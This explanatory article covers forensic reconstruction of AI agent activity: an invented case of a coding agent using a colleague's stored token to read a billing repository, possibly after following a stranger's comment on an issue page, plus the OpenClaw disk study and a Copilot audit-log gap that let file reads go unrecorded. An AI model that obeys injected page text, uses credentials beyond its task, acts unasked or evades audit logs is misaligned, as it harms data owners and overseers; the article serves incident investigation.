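# Explainable risk timelines and auditable investigative narratives for AI agent activity

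## What an investigative timeline of agent actions claims

An investigative timeline of AI agent activity is a chronological list of what an agent did, with each entry naming the record that shows it. People compile one after an agent does something unexpected, such as opening files outside its task or breaking into another company's servers, and use it to explain the incident to managers, customers, regulators or a court. Most of the rules for doing this well come from digital forensics, the examination of computers and their records for evidence.

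An **agent** here is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a company's data interfaces. An **agent run** is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. The run's **transcript** holds the instructions, the model's output, the tool calls and their results. The output may include a **chain of thought**, which is reasoning text that the model writes before it answers or acts. A **log** is a separate record in which a system, such as a code-hosting service, writes an entry for each event, whether or not the agent has any information about the logging.

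A **timeline** puts events from these records in order and ties each to its source. An **investigative narrative** also connects the events with statements about who acted, what caused what, and why. **Provenance** is the recorded origin and history of a piece of data or an action, including what produced it, from what, and on whose behalf. **Access history** is a narrower record of which identity or credential opened which resource, when, and under what permission. A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of permission, such as a password or a token, which is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password.

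*A complete formalized knowledge representation model for advanced digital forensics timeline analysis* (2019) describes event reconstruction as turning a set of events into a timeline of the case, and it requires rigorously collected evidence for each conclusion. This requirement is harder to meet than it looks because a narrative about an agent contains several kinds of conclusions that rest on different evidence.

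### A build repair

In an invented example, the build of a company's web shop fails (a build automatically turns source code into a working program). An engineer, Dana Ruiz, tells a coding agent to repair it. The agent reads the error and then opens a public issue page where strangers discuss faults in software the shop uses. One comment suggests copying the missing file from the billing repository (a repository stores code and its history) with whatever token the settings file contains. Soon afterwards, somebody uses such a token to read the billing repository, and the build passes. The next morning, the billing team asks who had read its code.

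| Time | Actor | Credential | Action | Resource | Source record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01:40 | Dana Ruiz | her own login | starts run 4417 with the instruction to repair the failing build | web-shop repository | transcript |
| 10:01:58 | run 4417 | the run's own account | reads the error: the file `rates.yaml` is missing | build log | transcript; build server's log |
| 10:02:31 | run 4417 | none | opens the issue page | outside website | transcript; company's web proxy log |
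| 10:02:54 | run 4417 | the run's own account | reads a settings file that contains a token | web-shop repository | transcript only |
| 10:03:07 | holder of the token | the stored token | reads the repository | billing repository | hosting service's access log |
| 10:05:20 | run 4417 | the run's own account | adds `rates.yaml`; the build passes | web-shop repository | transcript; repository history |

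Run 4417 is deliberately not named as the actor in the fifth row. The hosting service's log contains a token and a time. The transcript shows that the run issued a command to copy the billing repository at 10:03:05. Treating the command and the log entry as the same act is an inference, though probably a good one.

### Four statements about one row

An investigator might make four statements about what happened at 10:03:07:

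1. The event: the token read the billing repository at 10:03:07.
2. The attribution: run 4417 held the token and made the read.
3. The causal link: text on the issue page led to the read.
4. The intent finding: the run read the repository in order to obtain the missing file.

Incident reports tend to combine logged events and interpretation in a single sentence, such as "at 10:03:07 the agent, misled by an outside page, fetched a file from billing". A reader cannot tell from that sentence which parts come from a log and which are somebody's interpretation.

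Showing that an event happened takes the least evidence. An entry in the access log is enough if the service's clock was right, nobody altered the log, and the entry records a completed read, not a refused request. Builders of forensic tools have often assumed these conditions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion-detection and reconstruction systems treat time, notes that Hargreaves and Patterson's 2012 automated timeline method assumes a correct clock on the machine under investigation. ProTracer, a tracing system from 2016, assumes that the administrator has not tampered with the log. Its logging process also handles events from different applications out of order.

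The effect of a clock error depends on its direction and size. If the hosting service's clock ran four seconds slow, the read took place at 10:03:11, so the stated time is wrong but the other three statements still hold. If it ran a minute fast, the read took place at 10:02:07, before run 4417 had opened either the issue page or the settings file. In that case, somebody else used the token, and the comment on the page had nothing to do with it. The investigator can check for this error because the run's own command should then appear in the access log at about 10:04:05.

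The log entry alone does not establish the attribution, because a token works for whoever presents it. The investigator also needs evidence that connects this use of the token to this run, such as the command in the transcript, a matching network address, or a record of the process on the machine where the run took place, and some reason to exclude other holders of the token. Suppose the agent platform hung for a moment and started a second run on the same task, and the second run opened the same page and made the read while run 4417's own command failed. The event would still have happened, and the causal link and the intent finding might both be true of the second run. Only the attribution to run 4417 would be false. An investigator can also attribute an action to the model, the company that operates the agent, or a person, but each of these attributions needs its own evidence. That run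 4417 read the billing code does not establish that Dana Ruiz asked for it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw personal assistant, treats this distinction between what the agent did and what the user requested, knew or intended as the central question of such investigations.

The causal statement claims that the run would not have opened the billing repository if the comment had not been on the page. The run opened the page thirty-six seconds before the read, which shows only that the page could have mattered. The error message in the build log may have named the billing repository as the home of `rates.yaml`. If so, the run might have gone there without the comment, which would make the causal statement false but leave the other three true. Unusual wording shared by the comment and the command would be better evidence than the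 order of events. A stronger test would repeat the task many times in a copy of the environment, with and without the comment, and count how often the agent opens the billing repository. The counts would measure what the agent tends to do, so the cause of the read on that particular morning would still have to be inferred.

Intent is the hardest of the four claims to establish. The evidence for it comes from the run's instructions, its reasoning text, its other actions and experiments. Here the instruction concerned the build, the run used one file from the billing repository, and the chain of thought might contain a line saying the rates file is probably in billing. This evidence fits the missing-file reading. But the comment on the page might also have contained a request for coding agents to list the company's billing code in a public bug report, and the run might have read the repository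 to comply. The findings on event, attribution and causal link would then be correct, but the finding on intent would be wrong. Reasoning text about the rates file would count against this alternative but wouldn't rule it out, because researchers dispute how faithfully such text reflects what drove an action.

### What digital forensics asks of an account

Police forces dealt with doubtful computer records long before there were agents. The *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (Williams, 2012) set out four principles for police in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Investigators should not change data that a court may later rely on. Anyone who must handle the original data has to be competent to do so and able to explain how the handling affected it. Investigators keep an audit trail of every process they apply, so that an independent third party can examine those processes and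 reach the same result. The person in charge is responsible for all of this. According to the police listing for ACPO (2012), the National Standards Assurance Board reviewed the guide in March 2021 and found it dated but still current.

Courts have their own rules on which evidence they admit, but the principles are just as useful to a company that only wants to know what happened. Under these principles, the investigator in the build case should first copy the transcript, the settings file and the access log, and note who exported each, when and with which tool. This should happen before anyone goes back to the agent's workspace to ask the agent what it did, because doing so would add text to the transcript and might overwrite files.

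To show later that the copies have not changed, examiners compute a hash, a short value that a standard algorithm derives from the whole file. Lyle, Guttman and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Investigation Techniques*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain that this works because any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same value. A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed, so it cannot show whether someone altered the log earlier.

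Examiners need to document their reasoning as well as their handling of the evidence. ISO/IEC (2015), the international guideline on analysing digital evidence, asks them to record enough for independent scrutiny of their analysis. Lyle and colleagues want examiners to evaluate alternative hypotheses, note contradictions within the narrative, check whether times are accurate, and ask whether a trace comes from the user of the machine or from an intruder or malicious program. They also concede that an examination may miss evidence, and that two competent examiners may find different subsets of what is relevant. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes proposed in 2015 that reports should also state known errors and uncertainty. SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide* quotes the proposal but would put it in the guide's explanatory text instead of making it a separate principle.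 In the table above, the transcript is the only evidence that the settings file was read at 10:02:54. An honest report would say so, and would add that there may have been a second run and that the build log may have pointed to billing anyway.

### The example as a provenance graph

A table shows the order of events well, but it doesn't show clearly how they are connected. PROV is a standard notation for these connections from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) introduces its three kinds of node. An **entity** is a physical or digital thing, such as a file or a web page. An **activity** happens over time and uses or generates entities. An **agent** is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software. This definition is broader than the usual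 one in this field, so run 4417 and Dana Ruiz are both PROV agents.

The central part of the build case looks like this, with PROV's own names on the arrows:

```
new rates.yaml  --wasGeneratedBy-->     copying step
copying step    --used (10:03:07)-->    billing repository
copying step    --used-->               stored token
copying step    --used-->               copy command
copy command    --wasDerivedFrom-->     issue page
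copying step    --wasAssociatedWith-->  run 4417
run 4417        --actedOnBehalfOf-->    Dana Ruiz
```

The arrows point from later things to earlier ones, so a reader can trace a suspicious result back to its origins. In the primer's worked example, a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the chart back to the step that generated it, finds nothing wrong there, and continues back to the government dataset, which lacks the figures for one postal area.

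The drawing can show three of the four statements. The event is the `used` arrow with a time on it, and the attribution is `wasAssociatedWith`. The causal link is `wasDerivedFrom`, which Gil and Miles define as a relation between two entities in which one owes its existence or content at least partly to the other. The primer has no relation for intent. The closest concept is a plan, a set of instructions that an agent followed in an activity, and Dana Ruiz's request would qualify. But a plan is what somebody gave the run to do, and the run may have acted toward a different goal.

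All the arrows in the drawing look equally certain, which is a problem for investigators. The arrow to the billing repository comes from a log, but the one to the issue page is an opinion. In PROV, an investigator can group statements into a bundle and record who made the bundle and from what. The hosting service's arrows can then go in one bundle, the investigator's own in another, and a rival account, in which the command derives from the build log, in a third. PROV also allows incomplete graphs.

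Security engineers already generate similar graphs automatically from operating-system records. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes graphs of processes, files, network connections and users that an investigator traces backward from an alert to the root cause or forward to the damage. The backward trace is much less informative when it passes through a language model. The copy command may depend on anything the model had processed by 10:03:05, which includes the instruction, the error message, the issue page and the settings file. A graph linking the command to each of them would be complete, but it would not show which of them caused the command.

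### What agents change

Much of this would apply to a human intruder with a stolen password, but agents make several familiar difficulties worse and add one new kind of evidence.

Agents usually act under someone else's identity. Run 4417 used a colleague's token, so its read looked to the hosting service like any other use of that token. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) attributes the problem to evidence being scattered across parties. The service affected by the action has the account names and network traffic, but these do not identify the model provider, the session, or the customer behind it. The paper acknowledges that human attackers pose the same problem, but argues that it is more urgent for agents because they act at machine speed across many outside systems and can do harm that no operator intended.

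Agents also take instructions in ordinary language. In a conventional program, an examiner can find the line of code that opened a file. The instruction "Repair the failing build" doesn't specify which files to open, so Dana Ruiz and the billing team may sincerely disagree about whether it permits the agent to visit the billing repository. The comment on the issue page is also ambiguous, because an agent may act on text that a browser would only display, and nothing in the page's format marks whether the text is a command.

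Unlike a conventional program, an AI agent may leave a chain of thought about why it opened a file, written seconds before it did so. Investigators would be foolish to ignore this new evidence, but equally foolish to accept it as a true account of the agent's reasons, because the system under investigation produced it.

The forensic requirement that a third party reach the same result assumes that the same steps produce the same output, but a language model given the same task twice may act differently. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) therefore limits its guarantee to what the system logged at the time of the action and does not extend it to a re-run. It proposes a record that binds together the agent's identity, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the session, so that later alteration is detectable. A third party can still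 repeat the examiner's handling of the stored records and reach the same result. For experiments on the agent itself, a wording that SCL offers for the third police principle seems about right: a third party should, where possible, achieve the same "or comparable" result.

Finally, an **analyst**, the person who examines alerts and decides what they mean, can read only a small fraction of what is recorded. Ciocarlie and colleagues report that even organisations of modest size generate tens of thousands of security alerts a week, from event streams that can reach hundreds of millions of records a day. Their figures come from a 2019 source, before companies had agents adding to the stream. **Triage** is deciding which alerts to examine, in what order, and which to close. Analysts usually rely on a **risk score**, a number that ranks events or agent runs by how much they deserve examination.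 Every such choice leaves records unread, and one of them may be the entry at 10:04:05 that would have cleared run 4417. Williams accepts that investigators must limit their scope, provided they do so openly and write down why.

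## Reconstructing one agent from the files it leaves: the OpenClaw study

In the build example, the hosting service kept its own access log. A personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer may act for weeks without any outside party keeping such a record, so an examiner has to start with the disk. In *Foundations for Agentic AI Investigations from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out how much an examiner can learn from the disk alone. Their study, also circulated as *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, is to their knowledge the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

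OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to its owner's chat apps, files, browser and shell. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* describes a typical task, in which the agent watches a mailbox for security notices from vendors and messages the owner on Telegram when one names a product the owner runs. A process called the gateway runs all the time, passes incoming messages to the agent and carries out the agent's tool calls. The agent can schedule jobs and start subagents, which are additional agent runs that take over part of a task.

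### Comparing the disk before and after

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it stores data. They then set up a Debian Linux 13 virtual machine, saved an image of its disk, and installed OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3. They performed one action at a time, such as completing the setup, sending a text or voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent, and saved a new image after each. Consecutive images therefore differed by one known action and any background activity by the operating system.

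A script compared each pair and listed every file that was created, deleted or renamed, and every change to a file's content or timestamp. Gruber and Hilgert filtered out the background activity, opened the remaining files and checked their contents against what they had typed. Because they knew the true sequence of events, they could tell which trace belonged to which action. But the method shows only which traces an action can leave on a clean machine with one careful user. They did not assess how long the traces last, and they left out main memory, network traffic and the companion phone apps.

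### Which files answer which question

Almost everything OpenClaw leaves behind is in `.openclaw`, a hidden directory in the user's home directory. The richest source is the session transcript. A session is a long-lived conversation, and each exchange within it is a separate run. In the version studied, a transcript is a JSONL file, a text file with one self-contained record per line. Each record includes its own identifier and that of its parent record. An index, `sessions.json`, links each session's readable name to its transcript. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but only renames the transcript, so the conversation remains readable.

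| Question | Main evidence | What an examiner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent? | `openclaw.json` and its backups; `IDENTITY.md`, `SOUL.md` and `TOOLS.md`; `sessions.json` | its model, permissions, skills and standing instructions around a given time |
| How did it reason? | thinking blocks and model-change entries in the transcript | which model answered, and what reasons it wrote before a tool call |
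| What did it know? | `MEMORY.md`, `USER.md` and daily memory files; file reads and edits in the transcript | which facts the model probably had before it |
| How did it communicate? | messages in the transcript; channel settings; `credentials/`; `media/inbound/` | which account wrote, through which app, when, and with what attachments |
| What did it do? | tool calls and results in the transcript; `cron/runs/`; `subagents/runs.json`; logs in `/tmp/openclaw/` | which commands ran, with what arguments and output, and what the agent scheduled or delegated |

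The configuration file shows the settings on the day of the examination, but the examiner usually wants those from an earlier day. Each backup contains the time of its last change, so Gruber and Hilgert use the most recent backup from before the event to approximate the settings at that time. The list of tools available to the model is harder to recover. The summary in `sessions.json` may disappear, and the fuller lists in the runtime logs do not identify the session, so an examiner has to match them to a run by time.

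The agent's thinking blocks have no equivalent in conventional software. In a session from February 2026 that a Hugging Face user, cfahlgren1, posted as *openclaw-test / session.jsonl*, the user typed only "Hi". Under four seconds later the model wrote, "First session, BOOTSTRAP.md exists. Let me follow it." It then asked what the two of them should call each other. Its stated reason was the setup file and had little to do with the greeting. According to Gruber and Hilgert, the agent deletes `BOOTSTRAP.md` once setup is complete, so an examiner may well find the reason in the transcript after the file is gone. They consider reasoning traces the closest approximation to an agent's intent. That may be right, but the approximation could still be poor, and they add that these traces expose only part of the model's reasoning.

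What the agent knew depends partly on how each memory file reaches the model. OpenClaw inserts `MEMORY.md` into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. The daily memory files reach the model only if the agent follows an instruction to read the two most recent ones. A fact in `MEMORY.md` is therefore better evidence of knowledge than the same fact in a daily file, unless the transcript contains the call that read the daily file. When the agent edits a memory file, the transcript records the edit, so an examiner can rebuild earlier versions. The transcript does not record edits the owner makes in a text editor. In long sessions, OpenClaw replaces older conversation with a summary and marks the place with a compaction entry in the transcript. After that entry, the model may have lacked details that an examiner can still read earlier in the transcript.

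Messages from Telegram arrive with a header containing the sender's name, handle, numeric account number and the time. The header identifies the account, but someone other than its owner may have sent the message. The transcript also contains more than the user saw. With some models, such as Google's Gemini, OpenClaw forwards only the text that the model has marked as final, while reasoning and tool details stay on disk. An examiner who wants to know whether the owner was aware of an action needs to separate what was forwarded from what stayed on disk, because an owner who is told that the inbox is now tidy does not learn from that message which command the agent ran.

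Subagents make it easy to attribute an action to the wrong party. In a subagent's transcript, the task appears as a message from the user, although the parent agent wrote it. The parent's transcript contains the call that started the subagent, and `sessions.json` may also name the parent. OpenClaw keeps a register of subagent runs too, but by default it deletes each entry an hour after creating it. It can also be set to delete an entry as soon as the run completes.

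Investigators can check the transcript against the runtime logs, which separately record the start and end of each tool call under the same identifier. A call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone tampered with the transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours whenever its logger starts, so restarting the program during an incident can delete the logs needed for this comparison. An agent with an unrestricted shell under the owner's account could also alter both records, which is one reason for proposals to keep logs outside the agent's reach.

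### From a puzzling effect back to a request

Suppose that Ana Kovač receives a message from her assistant at nine in the morning and wants to know why. In this invented case, the transcript of the previous evening contains four records:

| Record | Parent | Role | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | earlier record | user | Telegram header for Ana's account, 18:02; asks for a reminder at 09:00 to renew her parking permit |
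| e2 | e1 | assistant | thinking block: a one-off scheduled job suits the request; tool call c7: create the job |
| e3 | e2 | tool result | answer to call c7: job 31 created, no error |
| e4 | e3 | assistant | tells Ana that the reminder is set |

An examiner works backward from the run history in `cron/runs/` (cron is the usual name for a scheduler on Linux), which shows that job 31 ran at 09:00. The definition in `cron/jobs.json` gives the job's schedule and content. A search of the transcripts for job 31 finds record e3, the response to call c7. That call is in record e2, directly after the thinking block, and the parent of e2 is Ana's message.

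These links vary in strength. Call c7 and its result share an exact identifier, so there is little doubt that they match. The parent identifier shows only that record e2 followed Ana's message in the conversation. The claim that her message was the reason for the call rests on the wording of the request and the thinking block, and on how well the two fit together. Gruber and Hilgert treat this stage as interpretation because it recovers no new traces and only relates those the examiner already has.

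### Who started the action

Once an examiner has traced an action to its origin, they can use the study's four-category scale to classify how far the agent acted on its own: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. Gruber and Hilgert give no examples of these categories, so the cases below are invented, based on the kinds of trace they describe.

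- **Directly instructed:** Ana asks for a reminder at nine, and the agent creates job 31.
- **Derived from an ambiguous instruction:** Ana writes that she doesn't want to miss anything about the permit. The agent creates a job that searches her mailbox every hour. Its thinking block cites her message, but she never mentioned her mail.
- **Started by the agent:** Ana asks when the permit expires. The agent answers and then starts a subagent to fill in the renewal form, and the only reason in its thinking block is that this would save her time.
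- **Indeterminate:** During a periodic check the agent emails the parking office. `HEARTBEAT.md`, the file that lists tasks for such checks, has a line about the permit, but no surviving transcript contains the edit that added it. Ana may have typed the line herself, or the agent may have written it in a session that is now lost.

The scale is useful mainly because an examiner using it must look for the instruction before calling an action autonomous. The OpenClaw study treats scheduled actions without a preceding user message as an indicator of autonomy, so the nine o'clock reminder would count as one even though Ana had asked for it fifteen hours earlier. An examiner who counts scheduled runs without tracing each job to its creation will overstate how much the agent did on its own.

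Some instructions also come from neither the user nor the agent. `BOOTSTRAP.md` is part of the software's setup, and the comment in the build example was a stranger's text on a web page. An action that follows such a text fits none of the first three categories well, and "indeterminate" would be misleading if the examiner knows where the text came from. It would be better to record the source of the instruction alongside the category. The study gives no rule for how vague a request must be before it counts as ambiguous, so two examiners could reasonably disagree about Ana's mailbox.

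### Why complete files would still leave doubt

Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same actions and held constant everything they could control, but OpenClaw did not always behave the same way. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to `HEARTBEAT.md`. An examiner who looked only in `cron/jobs.json` might wrongly conclude that nobody had requested a reminder.

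The OpenClaw study identifies three reasons why some traces vary from run to run. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different tools. The text that OpenClaw assembles for the model changes slightly as memory files change. Outside services return different answers at different times. Other traces stayed the same across runs, including configuration files, credential stores and directory layout. An examiner can expect to find these in their usual places, so their absence means much more than the absence of a particular tool call or memory entry.

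Variation also limits how fully an examiner can explain an action, even when all its traces survive. Suppose an examiner recovered all the inputs to Ana's request and ran the model on them a hundred times, and the model created a scheduled job in seventy runs and edited `HEARTBEAT.md` in the other thirty. Because the same inputs could produce either outcome, they could not fully explain why the agent chose the job that evening. According to the OpenClaw study, even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation. Experiments that vary an agent's instructions have the same limit as the repeated runs in the build example.

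The inputs are also incomplete in practice, because the study found that OpenClaw did not store the context window, the full text that the model receives for one response. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the context window second among the evidence that disappears fastest, after the working memory of the chips that run the model. They extend the warning about nondeterminism from agents to AI systems in general and add causes outside the user's machine. A provider may update a model without notice or route a request to a different one, so an examiner who repeats the request later cannot tell whether the same model is answering. They therefore call for a verifiable, timestamped record that links each behaviour to the model version and settings that produced it.

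The owner may also change the evidence unintentionally. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* advises owners to stop the program, close its network exposure, restrict who may message the agent and replace its credentials. These steps are sensible, but several alter settings that an examiner needs to see in their original state. Copying the whole `.openclaw` directory and the logs in `/tmp/openclaw/` right after stopping the program would preserve them with little effort.

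### Newer versions and other agents

OpenClaw has since started to record some of what the study found missing. *Trajectory bundles*, OpenClaw's documentation for a version that still stored sessions in files, describes a recorder that captures the compiled context, the system prompt and the tools sent to the model. It is on by default, but the owner can switch it off. In that version, the recorder kept only the latest 10 MiB per session and dropped the oldest events first, so a busy agent's record might no longer include the incident.

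The study's file locations have dated just as quickly. By October 2026, OpenClaw had moved sessions and transcripts into a database for each agent and treated `sessions.json` and the JSONL transcripts as leftovers from older installations. It also moved scheduled jobs and their run histories into database tables. Help Net Security warns that sessions created after the upgrade do not appear in an older build. An examiner who opened the data with the wrong version could therefore mistake a change of format for a deletion. The transcript records still have identifiers and parent identifiers, so the method of rebuilding a chain should still work, but the examiner has to establish the version before relying on any list of paths.

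As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the disk-comparison method on another agent. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, list the OpenClaw study among valuable examinations of single systems, next to work on the ChatGPT mobile app and on AI companion apps. Gruber and Hilgert did check whether their scheme fits other software, using traces that earlier researchers had reported for the ChatGPT app and for AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents. They sorted these traces into five categories: reasoning, identity, knowledge, communication and actions. Every AI-specific trace fit a category. However, the reasoning and actions categories stayed effectively empty for both systems, so the check hardly tested the two that matter most when an agent has done something unexpected. Gruber and Hilgert say the scheme needs hands-on analysis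 of more agents.

Other agents leave comparable traces. Anthropic documents that its coding agent, Claude Code, continuously saves sessions to transcript files on the user's machine. *Lab Notes* (2026), a practitioner's post about those files, points out that they have no tamper detection and that an intruder who controls the workstation can change or delete them. An open-source tool, AgentDFIR, already collects such traces from Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot. Someone would still have to perform known actions on a clean machine and compare the disks to learn which traces each of these agents reliably leaves.

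## Recording which files an assistant opened: Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, runs on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft writes the log of what it opens. An employee who asks Copilot to summarise a contract has no local copy of that log to alter. OpenClaw, by contrast, keeps its records on the owner's computer, where both the owner and the agent may be able to alter them. But an employer using Copilot can't inspect how Microsoft produces the log, so it has to trust that the log lists every file.

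### What an audit record contains

If a company has auditing switched on, the system adds a record whenever someone uses Copilot. According to Microsoft, one record usually covers a prompt and its response. Each record lists the user, the time and the program the user was working in. If a custom agent was involved, the record also lists the agent's name, identifier and version.

The most important field for access history is `AccessedResources`, which lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot opened to respond. Each entry can include the item's identifier, name and address, the kind of access (such as read, create or modify), whether it succeeded, and any policy that blocked it. It can also include the identifier of a sensitivity label, a marking such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to its files. Microsoft's description of these entries doesn't include a separate time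 for each item. If Copilot opened two files for one answer, the record shows both in the same interaction but doesn't give their order.

The record contains only an identifier for each message, not the text of the prompt or response. Microsoft stores the text elsewhere. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes finding it in compliance records in the user's mailbox, partly encoded but easy to decode. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* attributes the separation to privacy and security, because many administrators can read the audit log and an intruder with an administrator's account could otherwise harvest everything employees had typed. That seems a good reason, but it means nobody can learn from the audit log alone what the user asked for.

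According to a Microsoft guide, parts of which are now out of date, the records also do not identify the device, and Copilot use in Teams is not audited when transcripts are off. Records for other companies' AI applications exist only if the customer has turned on a paid service.

### One investigation, from metadata to text

In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating Copilot and its Azure AI services. Microsoft summarises the method as scope, context and signal. Investigators first establish who used the system, when, and through which service. They then work out what the system opened and whether that fits expected behaviour. Finally, they assess alerts, such as a suspected prompt injection (text in a document that a model may take as a command). All three steps use metadata, which is data about an interaction rather than its text. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook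 makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that the playbook directs investigators who need the text to eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting material for legal proceedings, or to DSPM for AI, a data-security tool.

In an invented case, Priya Nair, a buyer at a furniture maker, asks an agent in Teams about a coming negotiation with Halden, a timber supplier. A colleague built the agent, SupplierHelper, in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents. The agent tells her the company could pay up to €410 per cubic metre. The finance director recognises the figure from a confidential memo and wants to know whether the agent read the memo, who it was acting for, and whether its answer came from the memo.

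The investigator searches the audit log for that day's Copilot interactions under Priya's account and finds three. To filter them by the files in `AccessedResources`, Microsoft tells investigators to export the results and filter them offline. It is safer to match the memo by its identifier, because another folder may contain a file with the same name. One record, from 14:06, matches:

| Field | Value | What it supports |
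|---|---|---|
| `UserId` | Priya Nair's account | the interaction ran under her account |
| `AgentName`, `AgentVersion` | SupplierHelper, 12 | which agent took part, and in which version |
| `AppHost` | Teams | where the interaction took place |
| `AccessedResources`, first entry | `halden-limits.docx`; read; success; identifier of the label "Confidential" | the memo was opened |
| `AccessedResources`, second entry | `halden-contract.docx`; read; success | so was the current contract |
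| `Messages` | identifiers of one prompt and one response | where to find the text |
| `JailbreakDetected`, `XPIADetected` | false | Microsoft's detectors found no attempt to get round the model's restrictions and no injected command |

The jailbreak flag in the last row deserves little weight either way. TechInformed reports that the playbook treats a positive flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. A negative flag is just as fallible, since a detector can miss an injected command. The playbook also treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as worth checking, with the caveat that a heavy user or an automated workflow can produce as many.

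The record is good evidence that the agent read the memo under Priya's account, but it does not establish that she asked for the memo or knew it existed. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user can open, which would suggest that somebody had shared the memo too widely. That inference is less reliable for a custom agent. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) explains that an agent may reach another service under its maker's identity, so a user with few permissions can obtain data through it that she could not open herself. The investigator therefore needs to check the permissions of both Priya and the colleague who built SupplierHelper.

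The investigator now retrieves the text of the two messages to judge whether the agent used the memo in its answer. This may fail, since Microsoft says only that DSPM for AI "attempts to retrieve" the chat text. If Priya asked for the highest sensible offer and the figure of €410 appears in the memo but not in the contract or her prompt, the memo is very probably the source. If she typed the figure herself, the text can't show whether the agent used the memo. The investigator should also compare the answer with the memo as it stood at 14:06, in case somebody added the figure later.

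If the answer had contained only terms from the contract, the memo would still be in the list, because Copilot opens files while searching for an answer and may use nothing from some of them. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that opponents in a lawsuit could demand files on the grounds that Copilot had consulted them, however briefly.

### The requests that left no file in the log

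The investigation would have gone differently if the 14:06 record had not listed the memo. In August 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, disclosed that some Copilot records had this kind of gap. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how he was testing a product that relied on the audit log when he noticed, on 4 July, that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the log showing that it had opened the file. This depended on how the user worded the request. An employee could cause the omission deliberately, but Korman had found it by chance, so he concluded that many customers' logs were probably already wrong.

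He reported the fault to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the day after the fix. Office 365 for IT Pros then tried the kind of request that had caused the problem, and the record listed the files that Copilot had reviewed.

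Microsoft and Korman still disagreed about whether to tell customers. By Korman's account, Microsoft rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", and declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security vulnerability. Microsoft said it issues CVEs when customers must act to stay protected, and this fix would reach them automatically. On a call on 14 August, it told him it had no plans to disclose the fault. Korman concedes that withholding a CVE followed Microsoft's policy for faults with that rating. But he objects that companies use old audit logs to investigate incidents, comply with health-privacy law and provide evidence in lawsuits, and would keep relying on records that Microsoft knew were incomplete.

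Korman has the better argument. An automatic fix protects only the records written after it, and a customer who hasn't heard of the gap has no reason to doubt the earlier ones. It isn't clear how far back customers should doubt their records. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same fault a year earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* reported that Microsoft had known about it for months without informing the affected customers or the public.

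*Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, notes that nobody had reported direct harm from the fault. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a company would normally use the missing records to discover such harm.

### When a missing record is evidence

An investigator who finds no record of a read can conclude that no read took place only if the log captures every read of that kind. When the log captures most of them, its silence changes the odds by an amount that is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability, before anyone checks the log, that Copilot read the file, and let c be the share of such reads that the log captures. If the log never lists a read that did not happen, then:

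```
P(read | no record) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)
```

If p is one half, the probability falls to about 1% when the log captures 99% of reads, but only to about 17% when it captures 80%. It stays at one half when the log captures none.

Investigators have to choose a value of c that fits the specific suspicion. Before the fix, the log may have captured nearly all innocent requests but almost none from an employee who knew about the gap. An empty log would then be fair evidence that a random colleague had not read the memo through Copilot, but almost no evidence about a suspected thief. Records that did list a file were as reliable as before, because the fault left out entries but did not add false ones.

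To estimate c, one can open files on purpose and check whether each appears in the log, much as Gruber and Hilgert performed known actions on a clean machine. The result holds only for the requests tested and the date of the test. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) shows that such results can quickly become outdated. In late August 2025, Datadog's researchers changed a test agent's settings, waited 24 hours, and found that four kinds of administrative change were missing from the log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as recorded. Microsoft corrected this, and a retest in October found all four. In November two were missing again, and by March 2026 they still appeared only intermittently. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

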